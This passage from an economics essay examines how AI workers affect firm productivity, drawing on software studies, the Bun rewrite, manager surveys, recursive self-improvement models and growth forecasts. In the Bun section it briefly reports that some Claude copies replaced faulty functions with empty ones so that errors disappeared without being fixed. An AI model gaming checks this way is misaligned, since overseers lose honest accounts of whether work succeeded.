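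How much the lost scrutiny matters is unclear. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. These figures show no sudden drop in quality, but they would not capture faults that surface only months later. Review is also a bottleneck only while a team requires it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment.

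The gains also varied with the age of the code. Output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. Still, the pattern resembles what happened with electric motors, which helped most in factories designed for them.

None of these figures measures value added per worker. Suppose engineers make up 40% of the company's staff, and the company uses a 1.46-fold gain to write the same software with fewer engineers. It would need almost a third fewer engineers, which would reduce its total staff by 13% and raise value added per worker by about 14% before the cost of the AI. That is below the 20% yardstick, though the company could do better if it found profitable uses for more software. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, also rose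 from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

### From code to users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what happens after code is written, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and compared their output 21 to 30 weeks after the adoption date. The table shows the increases in output for three generations of tools. The first completes code as the developer types, the second edits code alongside the developer, and the third works alone on an assigned task.

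| Output | Code completion | Agents alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | 30% |

The paper's headline figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, are rounded sums of effects on different groups of developers. Demirer and his co-authors leave agents that work alone out of the sum for releases because such agents cannot publish a release themselves, but these agents might still lead to more releases by giving developers more finished work. The column for agents that work alongside the developer avoids both problems, and the fall from 109% to 20% is still steep.

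Some of the apparent loss between lines of code and commits is probably not real, because AI tends to write wordier code than people do. The later losses are harder to dismiss, because a developer has to combine many commits into a change that works, a colleague has to approve it, and somebody has to test the whole product and decide that it is ready.

Demirer and colleagues summarise these losses with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work that arrives from one stage and the human effort at the next. This is close to the 0.2 that Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks across the economy. Demirer and colleagues got their figure by fitting a model they call highly stylised to the few data points in the code-completion column.

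The estimate implies a strict limit on how much extra code can raise releases. Demirer and colleagues give the arriving work a weight of 0.75 at each stage. With these values and human effort held fixed, the constant-elasticity formula implies that an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59%. Four stages later, it would raise releases by only about 9%. But agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20%, more than twice that limit. Demirer and colleagues attribute such gaps to agents helping with later stages as well as with writing code, so a limit calculated for one generation of tools may not apply to the next.

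The two studies differ on why the gains grew over time. This matters to the disagreement between Patel and Amodei about whether missing abilities or slow users hold AI back. The study by He and colleagues links the growth to each developer's accumulated use, but cannot separate this from the effect of better models released in the same months. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. Their gains fell and levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. Gains did not rise in this way for early users of code completion, whose model did not change. This favours Patel's view that the models were the constraint, although code completion is also simpler to use, so its users had less to learn.

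### Many more apps, but no more use

Developers are releasing more software to the public. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new extensions for Google's Chrome browser more than doubled between 2023 and 2026, and the number of new Android apps recovered somewhat after declining. But in all three stores, total use of each month's new products in their first three months was flat or falling.

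Demirer and colleagues also found that a growing share of new products reached almost nobody. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. They conclude that the extra apps have not helped consumers find products that suit them better. But if the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rose by a third. Some consumers may have found a better app without using apps more.

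App stores are a demanding test because people have limited time to spend on their phones. The stores also exclude software that companies write for themselves. Established open-source software shows little change either. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026), a post on Answer.AI's website, tracks the 1,500 most downloaded Python packages. The median package had five or six releases in each year from 2018 to 2025. Developers may have had no extra work worth releasing, or they may release about every two months out of habit.

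### Half a million lines in eleven days

One project went much faster than these averages would suggest. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose automatic checks prevent many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he directed up to 64 copies of Claude at once and converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days.

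The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, according to Bun's published figures. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If each engineer had cost $250,000, the AI did the work for less than a quarter of the price, not counting Sumner's time. Nobody has tested his estimate, and he has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

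The goal was unusually clear because the new version had to do exactly what the old one did, so nobody had to work out what customers wanted. Bun also had more than a million automatic checks, written in a third language so that they worked on both versions. The AI used failed checks to find what to repair, and when every check passed, Sumner knew the conversion was nearly ready. The checks did much of what human reviewers did at the company He and colleagues studied. Separate copies of Claude also reviewed all the new code, with instructions to assume that it was wrong.

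Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself and could make every decision without a committee. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. He also kept correcting the process, first when copies of Claude interfered with each other's work and later when some replaced faulty functions with empty ones, which removed the error messages without fixing anything. A single success cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, but few business problems have all of them. For example, a company launching a new product cannot run a million checks to find out whether customers will like it.

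Even here, work continued after the code was written. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May 2026. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to it in June, and the programmer Willison (2026) found evidence of the change in his own copy. But in early July, almost eight weeks after the merge, other users could still get it only as a test version. Since the merge, the team had completed 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 new faults. If a conversion by hand would also have needed eight weeks of work after the merge, AI made the writing about 33 times faster but the whole project only about six times faster.

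The benefit to the business is also hard to value. The new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster. Sumner says the team would never have stopped other work for a year, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. AI therefore made a project worthwhile that the firm would otherwise have skipped. Comparing the project's cost with the pay of three engineers overstates the saving, because the firm would not have spent that money.

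### What managers report about whole companies

Most companies have no records as detailed as a software team's, so researchers ask managers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey that 1,719 people answered in May and June. Among respondents from companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling up AI agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity.

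However, the share of respondents who said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37%. The gains may still have grown, because a company whose gain rose from 1% of profit to 4% would be counted the same way in both years. But a large increase is less likely, because the share who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant also stayed the same, at about 6%. Some of the companies that have just scaled up agents may see the effect later.

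Two other kinds of evidence also suggest that gains have been small, though both are older than the latest agents. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had saved users about 3% of their time on average, and the records showed no significant change in earnings or hours. However, a gain that employers kept as profit would not appear in those records.

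Managers can report reliably on what their company did. In the McKinsey survey, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI. Managers are less reliable on how much AI helped, because they have to guess what would have happened without it. In a randomised trial that He and colleagues cite, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet afterwards they believed the tools had cut their time by about 20%. An executive has the harder task of estimating the effect across thousands of employees, and may also want to justify what the company has spent.

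### AI laboratories as users of their own AI

The companies that develop AI probably have more AI labour per employee than other firms. They can use new models before their customers can, and their staff know how the models work. If a large supply of AI workers transforms a firm quickly, the effect should appear at these companies first.

Much of the public discussion began with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company introduced Claude Code, and code output per person has risen eightfold. The 80% share alone is weak evidence about productivity. Total output would be five times as high if people wrote as much code as before and Claude's work came on top, but unchanged if Claude only replaced code that people used to write. The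 eightfold rise is more informative, but in Demirer and colleagues' data, a 17-fold increase in lines of code came with only 30% more releases.

Anthropic reported in its assessment of the model Claude Opus 5.5 that it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. An eightfold rise in code with less than a doubling in the pace of progress fits the pattern in the GitHub data. Writing code is only part of AI research, which also requires choosing experiments and waiting for them to run.

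OpenAI has published a chart of its researchers' daily spending on AI. As Willison describes it, the median researcher's spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, as much as many skilled employees earn. The chart does not show how much more research they complete.

In one test of research output, AI models made only small contributions, according to the news site The Decoder. The test was based on a contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record. METR estimated that people had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain. The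 AI models started from code that people had already improved many times, so the easy gains were gone.

That may be a general feature of research by AI. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. In this model, a laboratory could progress rapidly when it first puts agents on a problem, then much more slowly once they have made the easier discoveries. Better agents would also make some of the harder ones.

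### Whether the gains feed on themselves

In most firms, AI brings a one-off gain in the level of productivity. An AI laboratory could be different because it can use its own product to do research, so better AI speeds up the work that produces better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this feedback loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power.

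In their basic model, better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the search. Each link has an *elasticity*, which here means the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating if

e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

where e₁ is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of improvement, e₂ is their effect on AI's capabilities, and e₃ is the effect of those capabilities on the rate of improvement.

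With the invented values e₁ = 0.4, e₂ = 0.5 and e₃ = 0.8, the total is 0.8, so each time the algorithms become twice as efficient, their growth rate falls by 13%. If AI became twice as helpful in research, e₃ would be 1.6 and the total 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by 15%. A laboratory can therefore gain a great deal from AI researchers without passing the threshold.

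Cunningham and colleagues estimate where the laboratories stand using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many tests. They calculate that for AI progress to accelerate by itself, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, enough to double research productivity after about five points. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared has been 9% a point, which would double productivity after about eight. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the gain per point has been increasing and could pass 15% soon.

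The 9% figure relies on engineers' self-reports of how much AI helps them, and has the usual weaknesses of such reports. In a note from METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The loop could also weaken as AI improves, because research needs data, human judgement and computing power for experiments, and a shortage of any of these could slow it down.

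Even a strong loop would not show that other firms gain quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that most work requires. AI might improve rapidly in the narrow ones without becoming much better at running a factory or selling insurance.

### Why fast revenue growth does not settle the matter

The very fast growth in the leading laboratories' sales does not prove that AI workers have made them more productive. Labour productivity is measured by value added per worker, and value added excludes the large amounts that laboratories spend on computing power. Suppose a laboratory's revenue rises from $1 billion to $4 billion while its payments to cloud providers rise from $800 million to $3.4 billion. Its value added rises from $200 million to $600 million. If its staff grows from 1,000 to 3,000 over the same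 period, value added per worker stays at $200,000.

A real laboratory may well have done better than that, but its growth could have several causes. Customers pay for a better model whether people or AI agents did the research behind it, and a laboratory that gets more chips can serve customers it previously had to turn away. Isolating the contribution of AI workers would require comparing laboratories that have similar products and computing power but use AI to different degrees in their own work.

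Customers are paying AI laboratories more, which shows that they expect to benefit. But a company pays for AI tools as it uses them, and may not know for a year or more whether they were worth the money. Until then, what it pays the laboratory is a cost that reduces its value added.

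## How AI workers differ from people who are hired

Predictions about what AI systems better than today's would do for a firm rely partly on evidence about people, which applies only as far as an AI worker resembles a human recruit. Some differences between them would remove obstacles that slowed firms in the earlier studies, while others would create obstacles that human recruits don't face.

### Copying what one worker has learned

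A firm has to train each recruit separately, but it can copy what an AI system has learned, because that learning is stored in the system's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) or in written notes. Chatterji and colleagues use the term "machine-tacit knowledge" for skills that a machine has but cannot put into words. A firm can easily copy these skills to another machine, even though the human equivalent, such as a senior lawyer's instinct for a difficult case, is hard to pass on.

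The evidence on training costs and the Penrose effect applies less to AI workers because they can be copied. In the invented firm that doubled its staff, absorbing 100 newcomers reduced first-year output by 70 units. If the firm trained one AI worker with the same loss of output per worker and then made 99 copies, it would lose 0.7 units. Losing an expert would also do less harm, because the firm could run another copy for as long as the developer kept the model available.

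Some learning already spreads this way when people do the work. *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies* (Beraja and Talamàs, 2026) cites a study in which customer-support staff resolved about 14% more issues per hour when an AI assistant gave them suggestions. Novices gained most, apparently because the assistant passed on the habits of the best performers.

But copies also share the original's mistakes. Suppose a worker makes an error in 10% of cases and a reviewer misses 10% of those errors. Then 1% of cases still contain an error after review. If the reviewer is a copy of the worker and misses all of the worker's errors, 10% do. Real copies probably fall somewhere in between, especially if the reviewing copies have different instructions, as in the Bun conversion.

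The finding that surgeons' results depended on the hospital is also still relevant to AI workers. A copy of an AI keeps what the original learned at one hospital, but much of that may be useless at another.

### Speed, cost and the number of posts

A firm pays for an AI worker only while it runs, and could run a thousand for a single week. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. We can learn little from the visa lotteries about the effects of such a large supply, because no firm has an alternative equivalent to a million experts.

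AI workers do not have to fill a fixed number of posts. This difference matters most for the evidence on Soviet mathematicians, who competed with Americans for a limited number of university jobs. An AI system that proves theorems does not need a professorship, so its results could add to everyone else's. Competition for readers' attention would remain, and could get much worse.

A firm might also run out of suitable tasks. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, points out that somebody has to turn a messy need into a job that AI can attempt, by specifying it, supplying the data and checking the result. He calls this expense the "packaging cost". Suppose a solved problem is worth 1 and AI solves 80% of problems. If packaging each problem costs 0.5, the firm gains 0.3 on average before paying for computing power, so it has a reason to create more tasks. If packaging costs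 0.9, the firm would lose 0.1 on average, and additional AI workers would go unused even if they were free.

### AI as manager and reviewer

If AI could also manage and review work, it would ease both the shortage of experienced managers that Penrose described and the software company's shortage of reviewers. In the 100-day project described earlier, making skilled work instantaneous cut the total to 60 days. If 20 of those 60 days were spent waiting for the firm's own managers, and AI managers decided at once, the project would take 40 days, a speed-up of 2.5 times instead of 1.67.

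An AI manager would still have only the authority the owner gave it. In Sialkot, it might have noticed that the new die cost the cutters money, but somebody would have had to change their pay. Chatterji and colleagues expect firms to delegate tasks most readily when they can measure success. Deciding which products to develop may stay with people for longer, because the results take years to appear and have many causes.

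### Patel's fully automated firm

These differences have the largest effect when combined. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Patel describes a company in which AI does all the work and management. He assumes systems that can do basically anything a human can, and is "25% sure" that his description is roughly right.

A firm of AI workers would copy whole teams that already work well together, as well as individual stars, and so avoid the losses that star analysts suffered when they changed banks without their teammates. In Patel's example, copies of the chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers and handle everything from product strategy to customers' messages. Because the copies would share the same goals, the firm would not have employees like the Sialkot cutters, whose interests differed from the owner's.

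A central system would also learn from every conversation and decision its copies took part in, then send out new copies with that knowledge. The firm could use enormous amounts of computing power on its most important choices. Patel suggests $100 billion a year might be a sensible computing budget for Google's chief executive.

Finally, a successful company staffed by AI could copy itself. Patel takes this point from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that the best corporations have not cloned themselves and taken over every market because they consist of people, who are not easy to copy. In the Indian experiment, better management practices had hardly spread to other firms after nine years. If a firm could copy itself into new industries, good methods could spread without competitors having to learn them, which would weaken both step 2 and step 4 of the sceptical argument.

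This is a strong reply to Cowen because several of the inputs he expects to stay scarce, such as coordination and willingness to change, come from people. If AI supplied them too, they would no longer hold the firm back, though energy, regulators and customers still could.

The argument depends heavily on its starting assumption, since no existing firm works this way, and it holds only if the copies reliably pursue the company's interests. Patel concedes that shareholders would know roughly nothing about what their AI executives were doing, and that the firm would still have to test its plans against profits and losses. That can be slow. If it takes a year to learn whether customers will keep paying for a product, a million copies of the chief executive would not shorten the wait.

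### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

Amodei also assumes extremely capable AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days, and equally the idea that it would add very little. He proposes asking about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much a task benefits from more intelligence when nothing else changes. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five factors that could play the part of the planes:

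- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and fears restrict what people will accept. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
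- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

Intelligence can sometimes reduce the number of slow steps even if it cannot speed them up. Suppose a laboratory needs ten experiments in a row, each with a week of planning and three weeks of waiting for cells to grow. The series takes 40 weeks. Planning 100 times faster shortens it to just over 30 weeks. If better planning also reduces the number of experiments needed to four, the series takes about 12 weeks.

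Amodei therefore expects the other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve heavily at first and less over time, until only physical laws remain as absolute limits. He thinks about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes, drives more than half of progress in biology. He also thinks many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold, though that figure is an informed guess. As evidence, he notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and that it took 25 years for anyone to use CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, for gene editing. But early success also brings money and good colleagues, which could explain the repeated discoveries, and missed opportunities are easier to recognise in hindsight.

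Amodei's framework is close to Cowen's example of five inputs. They disagree mainly about how long the scarce inputs will stay scarce. Evidence about ordinary hiring cannot settle this, because ordinary recruits rarely get to redesign clinical trials. Amodei may also underestimate how intelligent AI will become. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly above the best humans for five to ten years. In a footnote, Amodei says that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that diminishing returns will limit the effect.

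### Where to assign scarce genius

The return to intelligence also depends on which questions a firm gives to its best people. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, model a manager who assigns questions to two kinds of worker. Routine workers reason from what is already known. Geniuses work out new answers, at a cost that rises with the distance d from existing knowledge. The value of an answer is

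routine worker: 1 − d/q, or zero if d is greater than q

genius: 1 − ηd²

where q is the distance beyond which a routine worker's guess is not worth acting on, and η is how steeply the genius's costs rise. With the invented values q = 0.25 and η = 2, the results are:

| Distance from existing knowledge | Routine worker | Genius | Gain from using the genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
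| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The manager should give a scarce genius the questions just beyond what routine workers can answer, because the gain is largest there. In a hospital, a top specialist would first see patients who were slightly too hard for the junior doctors to diagnose, and then turn to the most obscure cases.

Agrawal and colleagues expect managers at first to give AI geniuses the same kinds of question as human geniuses, which would push the humans towards the most novel ones. Later, they expect managers to send routine questions to AI too, and routine workers may lose all their work if AI becomes nearly as efficient as a human genius.

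In this model, the value of extra geniuses also declines, but much more gently than in the weak-link models, because half of the questions previously had no useful answer. Suppose questions are spread evenly over distances from 0 to 0.5. If the firm has geniuses for a tenth of them and assigns them well, the average gain on those questions is about 0.86. Giving all the remaining questions to geniuses adds an average of 0.55 each. However, in the model, an answer has value as soon as someone has it. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Agrawal and Gans's warning that AI's proposals may look persuasive on paper and then fail in production because of poor data or human factors, so firms will need to run trials.

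### Where a human recruit has the advantage

A recruit makes mistakes too, but an employer usually knows what kinds to expect. Checking AI can use up much of the time it saves. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) assumes that people check everything AI does, because one error could cost far more than the task is worth. If AI handles a share r of the tasks, the human time needed, as a fraction of the original, is

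(1 − r) + (c + e × w) × r

where c is the time to check one task, e is the share of tasks with errors, and w is the time to redo one. Suppose AI handles 80% of tasks and gets 10% of them wrong, and redoing a task takes as long as doing it by hand. If checking takes a fifth of that time, the firm still needs 44% of its original staff time. If checking takes three-fifths, it needs 76%. In this model, the checkers must also know enough to do AI's tasks themselves, so the firm cannot save money by hiring less knowledgeable ones.

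AI also starts without knowledge of the firm. As Patel argued about onboarding, it can read the files far faster than a recruit can, but files leave out much of what Penrose thought managers learn by working together. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that employees who can supply this context may become particularly valuable. A firm that dismissed them to save on wages could make its AI workers less useful.

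Legal liability can keep people in jobs that AI can do. Garicano gives the example of radiology, where the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 a model had beaten radiologists on some tests. Yet according to Garicano, demand for radiologists and their pay were at record levels in 2025. He attributes this to liability and to the variety of real cases. If every scan needs a radiologist, the number of radiologists limits the number of scans, however cheap the AI becomes.

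Customers and regulators also remain human, at least for now. If a firm uses AI to produce ten times as many sales proposals or drug applications, the people who read them will not have ten times as many hours to do it. Firms that hired skilled people faced the same limits, so the evidence on slow approvals and slow customers applies almost equally to AI.

### Starting without old routines

A new firm can design its processes for AI from the beginning, so the histories of AT&T's operators and steam-powered factories are weaker evidence about start-ups than about existing firms. Chatterji and colleagues see the high cost of reorganisation as an opportunity for new firms. But a new firm still has to find customers, money and permits, and a rival with the same AI could quickly copy a process the firm built with it.

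New firms also have much to learn, and Beraja and Talamàs estimate what the economy would gain if they learned faster. Firms become more productive as they gain experience, and founders discover only gradually whether their business is viable. The economists imagine a technology that makes young firms as productive, on average, as mature ones and lets founders recognise in advance which projects would fail early. In the long run, it would multiply total output by

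(y × l)^(1−v)

where y is the size of mature firms relative to the average, l is their expected lifespan relative to the average, and v measures how well a firm can put extra workers to use. With v = 0.75, a firm that doubles its staff produces only 68% more.

In the main example, mature workplaces are those that opened before 1977. In 2023 they had 2.69 times as many employees as the average American workplace, and their expected lifespan was 68 years, about 7 times the average of roughly 10. These ratios give (2.69 × 7)^0.25, or 2.08, so output would roughly double. The exponent reduces the gain because the improved firms all compete for the same workers. Speeding up only the first six years of learning would raise output by about 24%.

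Most of the increase comes from having more firms, because the model keeps the number of start-ups constant while each firm survives longer. If a shortage of managers kept the number of firms fixed, the gain could be as low as 28% in the main example (2.69^0.25 = 1.28) and 5% in the six-year version.

The model compares two long-run situations and leaves out how long the change between them would take. As a rough estimate from the published survival figures, if existing workplaces kept closing at the usual rate and no new ones closed, the country would have only about 16% more workplaces after six years, compared with seven times as many eventually. By the same formula, the longer lifespans would have raised output by about 4% by then. The gain from young firms' higher productivity could arrive sooner.

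The doubling also assumes a technology that works perfectly. Beraja and Talamàs cite a study in which AI agents predicted the survival of start-ups better than experienced investment analysts did, but picking likely survivors from a list is easier than knowing which business to found. Their model also leaves out how new firms with better ideas replace old ones. The industries with the most to gain are not generally the ones where language models can help with most tasks. Couriers, for example, have the largest estimated gain, but their work is mostly physical.

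### Evidence from start-ups built around AI

Some young companies have earned a great deal with very few people. Lovable, a Swedish company whose AI builds software from written descriptions, said in July 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million with 45 employees, eight months after launch. A month earlier, the website company Wix agreed to pay about $80 million for Base44, a similar service that was about six months old and had eight employees.

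These cases show that a tiny firm can grow very quickly, but some tiny firms did so before generative AI. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, and WhatsApp had 55 when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in 2014. Lovable and Base44 sell AI, so their revenue partly reflects demand for a new product and does not necessarily mean that AI made their own staff more productive. Their revenue per employee (about $2.2 million at Lovable) also overstates value added per employee, because they pay AI developers for every request their customers make.

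The greater problem is that famous start-ups are famous because they succeeded. By the survival figures above, about a quarter of new American workplaces close before they are two years old, and more than half before they are six. Failures of AI start-ups usually attract attention only when they are large. Builder.ai, a London company that promised to make it easy to build an app with AI, had raised more than $400 million before it became insolvent in May 2025. Suppose founders start 10,000 AI companies and one in a thousand becomes a spectacular success, the same rate as among other start-ups. Newspapers could then report ten spectacular successes even though AI had not improved the founders' chances.

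A fair study would start with every company founded in a given period, classify each by its plans for AI before anyone knew the outcome, and include the firms that later closed. It would also have to account for founders' ability, since the most capable founders may be the most eager to use AI. Some governments and universities hold competitions for start-up grants or places on training programmes. If they drew lots among the applicants that narrowly qualified, and gave the winners a large budget for AI workers, researchers could measure how much those workers add to a firm with no old routines to change.

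## What forecasts of AI-driven growth assume about firms

A gain in the level of productivity adds to growth only while it is spreading, so forecasters have to assume how fast it will spread as well as how large it will be. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but they note that economies have usually taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

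### From a firm's gain to national growth

If every firm gains a fraction G over T years, growth is higher by (1 + G)^(1/T) − 1 in each of those years.

| Gain in every firm | Years it takes | Added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 5 | 0.7 points |
| 10% | 5 | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 20 | 0.5 points |
| 100% (a doubling) | 5 | 14.9 points |

These figures are calculations rather than forecasts. They assume that the number of workers stays the same and that growth would otherwise be zero, which makes little difference except in the last row.

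The 3.6% in the top row is the average gain at the Belgian firms that hired strategy consultants. Although this is far below the 20% yardstick, national growth would rise by more than Cowen expects from AI if every firm achieved it. But most of this gain seems to have come from employing fewer people, so it would raise national output only if those people found productive work elsewhere.

The calculation also assumes that all firms start at once. Suppose instead that each firm gains 10% but the starting dates are spread evenly over twenty years. For most of that period, annual growth is about half a percentage point higher whether each firm takes one year or five to improve. Evidence on hiring mostly measures how quickly a firm improves after the new people arrive, which has little effect on national growth if many firms start late.

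### Cowen's half a point

In February 2025, Cowen wrote that AI would raise economic growth by half a percentage point a year, which he called "very much a guess". He set no end date but mentioned compounding over a few decades. After thirty years, an economy growing at 2.5% a year is 16% larger than one growing at 2%. Every firm would have to gain only about an extra 2.5% every five years to add half a point to annual growth, but it would have to keep doing so.

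Cowen's reasons include regulation and the O-ring argument, but he starts with the *Baumol-Bowen cost disease*, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of the economy. Suppose a country spends equal amounts on software and nursing, and people always buy the two in the same proportions. Productivity rises by 4% a year in software and not at all in nursing, so total output grows by 2% a year at first. After 35 years, software costs a quarter as much to make and accounts for only a fifth of spending, so growth has fallen to 0.8%. Total output can never more than double, no matter how much productivity rises in software. Cowen expects more efficient AI to strengthen this tendency, because government and other slow sectors will not use it well for a long time.

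He also relies on the history of technology. He expects AI to spread faster than electricity did, but thinks even well-informed observers usually underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread. Half a percentage point would be a large effect by historical standards. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the steam engine added 0.2% a year to productivity growth for twenty years in the nineteenth century, then 0.38% a year for another twenty.

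Two of his other reasons do not concern how firms work. One is that market prices do not imply a rapid transformation, although traders know about AI. The other is that American growth has rarely been far from 2% a year, for reasons he says he cannot model satisfactorily. This steady growth could also count against his own forecast, because it already includes the gains from electricity and computers, and AI might likewise only keep growth at its usual rate.

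### Estimates by economists and official bodies

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu, by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, by the OECD and by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, includes AI in its outlook. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* gives the size of CBO's allowance for AI. AL24 News carries a Reuters report of the January 2026 forecast by the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

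| Forecast | Date | Period | AI's addition per year | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | next ten years | 0.07 points of TFP growth | AI takes over few valuable tasks |
| CBO | February 2026 | 2026–2036 | 0.1 points of productivity growth | wider use of generative AI |
| Penn Wharton | 2025 | to 2035 | about 0.15 points of GDP growth (1.5% in total) | gradual, modest gains |
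| IMF | January 2026 | medium term | 0.1 to 0.8 points of world growth | speed of adoption, countries' readiness |
| OECD | 2025 | ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth | countries highly exposed to AI |
| Cowen | February 2025 | no end date | 0.5 points of GDP growth | slow sectors and human bottlenecks |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | next ten years | 0.5 to 1.3 points of TFP growth | adoption, share of tasks worth automating |
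| Inference Magazine | about early 2025 | "near future" | 3% to 9%, probably near the lower end | AI agents take over many office tasks |

Cowen, the sceptic in the exchange with Patel, is therefore more optimistic than CBO or Acemoglu, although the forecasts use different measures. In the standard formula, with a weight of a third on capital, an extra percentage point of TFP growth eventually raises labour productivity growth by about 1.5 points, because firms respond by investing in more equipment.

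Acemoglu's estimate is far below Aghion and Bunel's, although MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that both papers use the same formula. It essentially multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average cost saving on that work. If AI affects 5% of the work and cuts its cost by 14%, productivity rises by 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. If it affects 20% and cuts the cost by 30%, the gain is 6%, or about 0.6 points a year. Acemoglu chose low inputs because he judged that most of the tasks AI could help with were low in value or could not yet be automated reliably. Aghion and Bunel started from estimates of what GPT-4 could do, so inputs based on today's models might well be higher.

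The formula does not account for firms reorganising or inventing new products. It also assumes that a saving on one task reaches the final product in full, which the evidence from software makes doubtful.

CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average economic growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. The rate is low largely because the population, and so the workforce, grows slowly, which offsets faster productivity growth.

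Managers' expectations are close to Cowen's guess. *High hopes* (Klement, 2026) summarises answers from the survey of almost 6,000 executives described earlier. On average, they thought AI had raised productivity by about 0.3% over the previous three years and would raise it by 1.4% over the next three, or just under half a percentage point a year.

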